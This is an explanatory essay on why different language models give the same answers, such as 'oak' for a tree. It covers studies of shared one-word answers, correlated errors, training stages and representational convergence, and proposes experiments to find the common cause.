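"Oak" is one of many answers that language models share. Parikh gave 105 models 96 short prompts, eight times each, and counted exact matches between their one-word answers. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of the answers, such as "hammer" for a tool (95%) and "carrot" for a vegetable (92%). Agreement was weaker in categories without an obvious example, such as virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", made up only 23%. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

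Asking for a single word does not cause the agreement, since 95% of replies still named "oak" first when Parikh removed that instruction. Models that avoid the most common answer also tend to give the same alternative. When models were asked for a condiment, 91% of the answers other than ketchup were mustard.

People's answers vary more than the models' do. Psychologists had recorded people's first answers for 20 of the same categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. Only 31% of people said "oak". The comparison is rough, because the people were American students in about 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. One of the two exceptions was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States first and the models named it in 2 of 820 answers.

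### Longer answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for agreement in longer answers in *Artificial Hivemind*. They chose 100 requests from about 26,000 real ones with no single right answer, and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 is identical. When two different models answered the same request, their answers had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

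Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to one request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction.

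Counting ideas directly also shows strong agreement. A river appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors about time in Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample, and in 90.2% of those in the original answers. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has collected human answers to the same request, so the models may be no more uniform than people here. Parikh's results are easier to interpret because they require no similarity threshold and include a rough human comparison.

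### Agreement on wrong answers

If ten students write that 7 × 8 is 56, they agree partly because the answer is correct. If all ten write 54, their agreement must have another cause, such as a misprint in their textbook. Shared mistakes are therefore especially useful evidence about why models agree.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies and architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of cases, although Kim and colleagues knew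 of no published connection between them.

Random guessing is also a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If three wrong options attract 60%, 30% and 10% of errors, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong option in 46% of the cases where both err (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). Mistakes in the answer key could add to the measured agreement, because accurate models would give the same correct answer and have it marked wrong.

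Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, by chance they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 1.3%. Their chance agreement is therefore 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose with accuracy among 130 models, even though they compared only models from different developers.

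Choosing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, helps less than one might expect. The probability that two models are both wrong about a claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained probes to read from 15 models' activations whether a claim was true. The average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. With error rates of 30%, that difference would reduce shared errors only from 16.6% to 14.5% of false claims. In the experiments, differences in accuracy mattered more, and choosing different families had no consistent benefit. Whatever makes models err together is therefore mostly not specific to one family. Some of it could come from the experiment, because every probe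 learned from the same labelled claims.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so even forecasters with nothing else in common would have correlated errors.

### What a common cause would have to do

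A common cause is one factor that influences several outcomes and thereby accounts for their correlation. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a test for one in a book published in 1956. If C is the common cause of A and B, then holding C fixed removes the correlation between them:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

Philosophers say that C "screens off" A from B. Suppose half of a group of universities are in the United States and half are in France. Each student names a country, and the probability of "the United States" is 0.7 for an American student and 0.1 for a French one. Overall, the probability is 0.4, so two unrelated answers would both be "the United States" 16% of the time. Two students from the same university both give that answer more often:

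0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.25

The country is the common cause, so the excess disappears once we know which country the university is in. If it is in the United States, for example, the probability is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, as it would be for independent answers.

Nearly all language models learned from large collections of web text and then went through post-training. A survey of finished models includes few that lack either, so it gives little evidence about whether these shared steps explain why the models agree. Similarly, a survey of only American universities would find the same answer almost everywhere, but it would not show that the country mattered.

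### Six candidates

| Possible explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Coincidence | Different models usually favour different answers |
| Word frequency | The most frequent word in each category wins |
| Shared training text | Models already favour the same answers after pre-training, and would favour others if the text were different |
| Post-training | Agreement appears or grows when companies turn a base model into an assistant |
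| Training on other models' outputs | Models share arbitrary habits and mistakes with the models whose text they learned from |
| Convergence on what is true | Agreement grows with ability, but mainly on questions with a right answer |

We can rule out coincidence. Even if there were only five plausible trees and each model favoured one at random, the probability that at least 100 of the 105 models favoured the same tree would be below 1 in 10⁶⁰.

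The other explanations could all be true at once. People might write about oaks as typical trees, models might learn this association in pre-training, and post-training might strengthen it. The question would then be how much each contributes to the agreement between models.

### Is "oak" just a common word?

Parikh tested the frequency explanation by imagining a model that picks from all the words the real models gave, in proportion to how often each occurs in ordinary text. "Potato" is about three times as frequent as "carrot", so this imaginary model would say it about three times as often as "carrot". The real models said "potato" in 4 of 828 answers. Across the categories, the models' top answer had an average share of 63%, compared with the 12% that sampling by frequency would give it.

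The models' top answer was the most frequent candidate in only 14 of 96 categories. If training or a low temperature made models exaggerate word frequency, the most frequent word would dominate each category, and it would usually be a different word from the one the models favoured.

Frequency still has some influence, since more frequent words tended to receive more answers within a category. The test also concerns how often a word appears in text of any kind, so it doesn't rule out that models learned from how often people write "oak" as an example of a tree, which would be an effect of shared training text.

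### Where in training the agreement appears

Some developers publish copies of a model from each stage of training. Parikh gave the 96 prompts to these copies and measured how often they gave the answer most common among the 105 models.

| Stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 25% | 5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54% | 37% | 22% |
| After preference training | 58% | 43% | 19% |
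| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 42% | 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the largest increase in all three. Part of the increase occurs because base models often continue the prompt instead of answering it. To separate this effect from a change in preference, Parikh took about six common answers in each category and checked which one the base models gave the highest probability. This answer was the overall favourite in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning did not raise this share in the larger OLMo model, but it made the favourite more probable relative to the other answers. In most categories, then, the preference existed before fine-tuning, which made it stronger and more visible.

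Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the fine-tuning data. They trained a base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the topics they later tested. For four of the five topics, the model still used one metaphor clearly more often than any other. They then repeated the training with one added metaphor per topic. When the added metaphor was the one the model already used most, its share rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When the added metaphor compared the topic to food, as in "Time is a sandwich", the model didn't adopt it, and 48% of its metaphors for time were still rivers.

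Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. That is too strong as a general claim, because their model did learn an implausible metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times. Real fine-tuning datasets are also far larger and could contain many repetitions.

Their tests found that each base model tended to use one comparison for a given subject, but different models sometimes used different ones. After an opening such as "Sure! Happy to help", the Llama base model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while the OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Pre-training may therefore leave a model with several likely comparisons, and later training may help determine which one it uses most.

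Later training can also reduce agreement. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same base model, but judging by the other models' answers, v3.2's answers were on average only about a third as probable as v3-0324's. Most of this difference came from v3.2 sampling more widely. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, the gap, measured in bits, shrank to about a third of its size.

### Learning from each other's text

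"Serendipity" has a different history from "oak". When Parikh asked OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word, none of the base model's 199 valid answers was "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%. The word is rare in the fine-tuning data, but some examples include an imaginary tool that returns random words, and it returns "serendipity" most often. A language model wrote these examples, so OLMo may have picked up that model's tendency to produce the word. The evidence is only correlational, and later training reduced the word's share to 2%.

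In the forum thread *What’s up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, someone reported that assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all told the same joke about scientists not trusting atoms. Commenters suggested that models had learned the joke from published chatbot conversations, that human raters have similar tastes, or that companies train on each other's outputs. Agreement on one-word answers should have risen most during preference training if raters' tastes were its main cause, but it did not in the pipelines that Parikh tested.

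Parikh also found that models from the same family share particular rare answers more often than their general tendency to give rare answers would predict. One would expect this if they had learned from some of the same unusual text, or from one another. A model can learn to say "serendipity" from examples that contain the word, so the finding does not require subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference for an animal from lists of numbers.

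### Do models converge on reality?

A more ambitious explanation is that better models become more alike because they learn about the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that models' internal representations grow more similar as the models improve, even if the models are trained on different data, or one on images and another on text. On this view, the representations are converging on a single statistical model of reality.

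Since neurons in different models don't correspond, researchers ask whether both models treat the same inputs as similar. For instance, sentences about oaks and elms might be close together in each model and far from sentences about sofas. A common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

CKA = Σ K(i,j) L(i,j) / √(Σ K(i,j)² × Σ L(i,j)²)

K(i,j) is the similarity of inputs i and j in one model, L(i,j) is their similarity in the other, and the sums run over all pairs. The result is 1 if the two sets of similarities are proportional to each other.

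Later tests qualify the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, argues for a more modest version. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that larger models and comparisons over many layers can inflate agreement scores, and that agreement about which inputs are close neighbours held up better than agreement about the overall layout. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found the reverse, with stronger agreement about the layout than about neighbours, and stresses that the result depends on the measure and the texts.

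*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) acknowledges that it is also unclear what the models are converging on. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four models grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms. That suggests the models learned which words occur together in text more than what the words mean. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a weaker reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. A language model's observations are texts. English texts may treat oaks as more typical than maples, even though no fact about trees makes "oak" a better answer than "maple".

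### Similar inside, different answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether similar representations lead to similar answers. They gave 16 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. In each model, they found the first layer from which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The models represented the problems similarly before that layer (average CKA between models of 0.875) but diverged after it as they computed their answers (0.274).

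Higher similarity also did not mean more agreement. Pairs of models had a similarity score of 0.951 on problems they answered differently and 0.906 on problems they answered the same way. Untrained models with random weights were more similar (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so a high score can reflect shared architecture rather than anything the models learned.

In the causal part of their study, Usama and Chang removed the activation directions that best predicted whether a model would be right. This changed only 1.5% of answers in the first version of the test and 5.5% in a broader one. They conclude that models share information about correctness but don't use it much.

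The intervention removed only the directions related to correctness and left the rest of what the models shared, so these results don't show that shared representations have little influence on answers in general. A signal that a model is likely to be right doesn't necessarily help it choose between A and B. The evidence that models share this signal is also weak. A probe trained on one model predicted another's correctness with 66% accuracy, but always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9%. The study is more convincing as a warning that two models can have a high CKA and still produce their answers differently.

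### A trace from every model

Suppose every company gave researchers access to its models, and the researchers obtained a complete trace of how each of the 105 models produced one "oak", without the gaps in today's attribution graphs. Each trace would explain why that model assigned "oak" such a high probability.

The collection would also show whether the models reach the answer in the same way, which nobody could learn from Parikh's counts. One model might have a general mechanism for finding the most typical member of a category, while another might have memorised "oak" as the reply to this request during fine-tuning and might give a different tree if someone reworded the request. The clock and pizza networks show that different methods can produce the same answers.

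A common cause of the models' agreement has to influence all of the models. The traces don't identify one, because each trace covers only the causes of one answer, and one model's scores have no effect on another model. The traces would still pass Reichenbach's test, because once we know the scores that each model computed, its answer gives no further information about any other model's answer. Passing the test is therefore not sufficient to identify a common cause.

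The prompt does appear in all 105 traces, but models that each favoured a different tree could have received the same prompt.

If the traces went back through training, as Lewis's defenders would want, they would include any texts and methods the models had in common, and the common cause would be among these. But the traces would also include everything else the models share, such as the English language, next-token prediction and similar instructions to be helpful. Like the histories of the London births, or a survey confined to American universities, they would not show which of the shared factors mattered.

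### What comparing the traces could reveal

Comparing traces would help narrow the candidates, but researchers would first need a way to match the parts of different models. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a single set of features for four language models. In one check, 88 of 90 features received the same interpretation in all four. The researchers also activated features artificially and compared the words that each feature promoted. One feature for geology promoted words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma 3 and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. Other features promoted incoherent fragments, so the matching is incomplete.

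With such a tool, researchers could look for the same steps in many traces. If most of the models used a feature for typical trees, this would explain more generally how they arrive at "oak", but not why so many of them developed that feature. If they used very different steps, a shared mechanism would be unlikely, though they could still have learned the same association from the same text.

Arbitrary similarities would be more informative. A teacher who finds the same unusual spelling mistake in two essays suspects copying. Similarly, if two companies' models reached "oak" through the same irrelevant association, that would suggest one had learned from the other's outputs or both had trained on the same unusual data.

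The most useful traces might come from models that do not say "oak", or from copies of one model before and after fine-tuning. If the steps leading to "oak" were already present in the base model and fine-tuning only strengthened them, that would support Fortier and colleagues' account. If the steps first appeared after fine-tuning, researchers would know to investigate that stage.

To establish the cause, researchers would then have to change the training. Parikh proposes fine-tuning an open base model with and without the examples that contain "serendipity". For "oak", researchers could pre-train small models on text in which "oak" and "maple" were swapped throughout, then fine-tune some on examples written by people and others on examples from existing assistants. If all the models produced "maple", the cause would lie in the pre-training text. If only the models fine-tuned on examples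 from assistants produced "oak", training on other models' outputs would be enough to make models agree.
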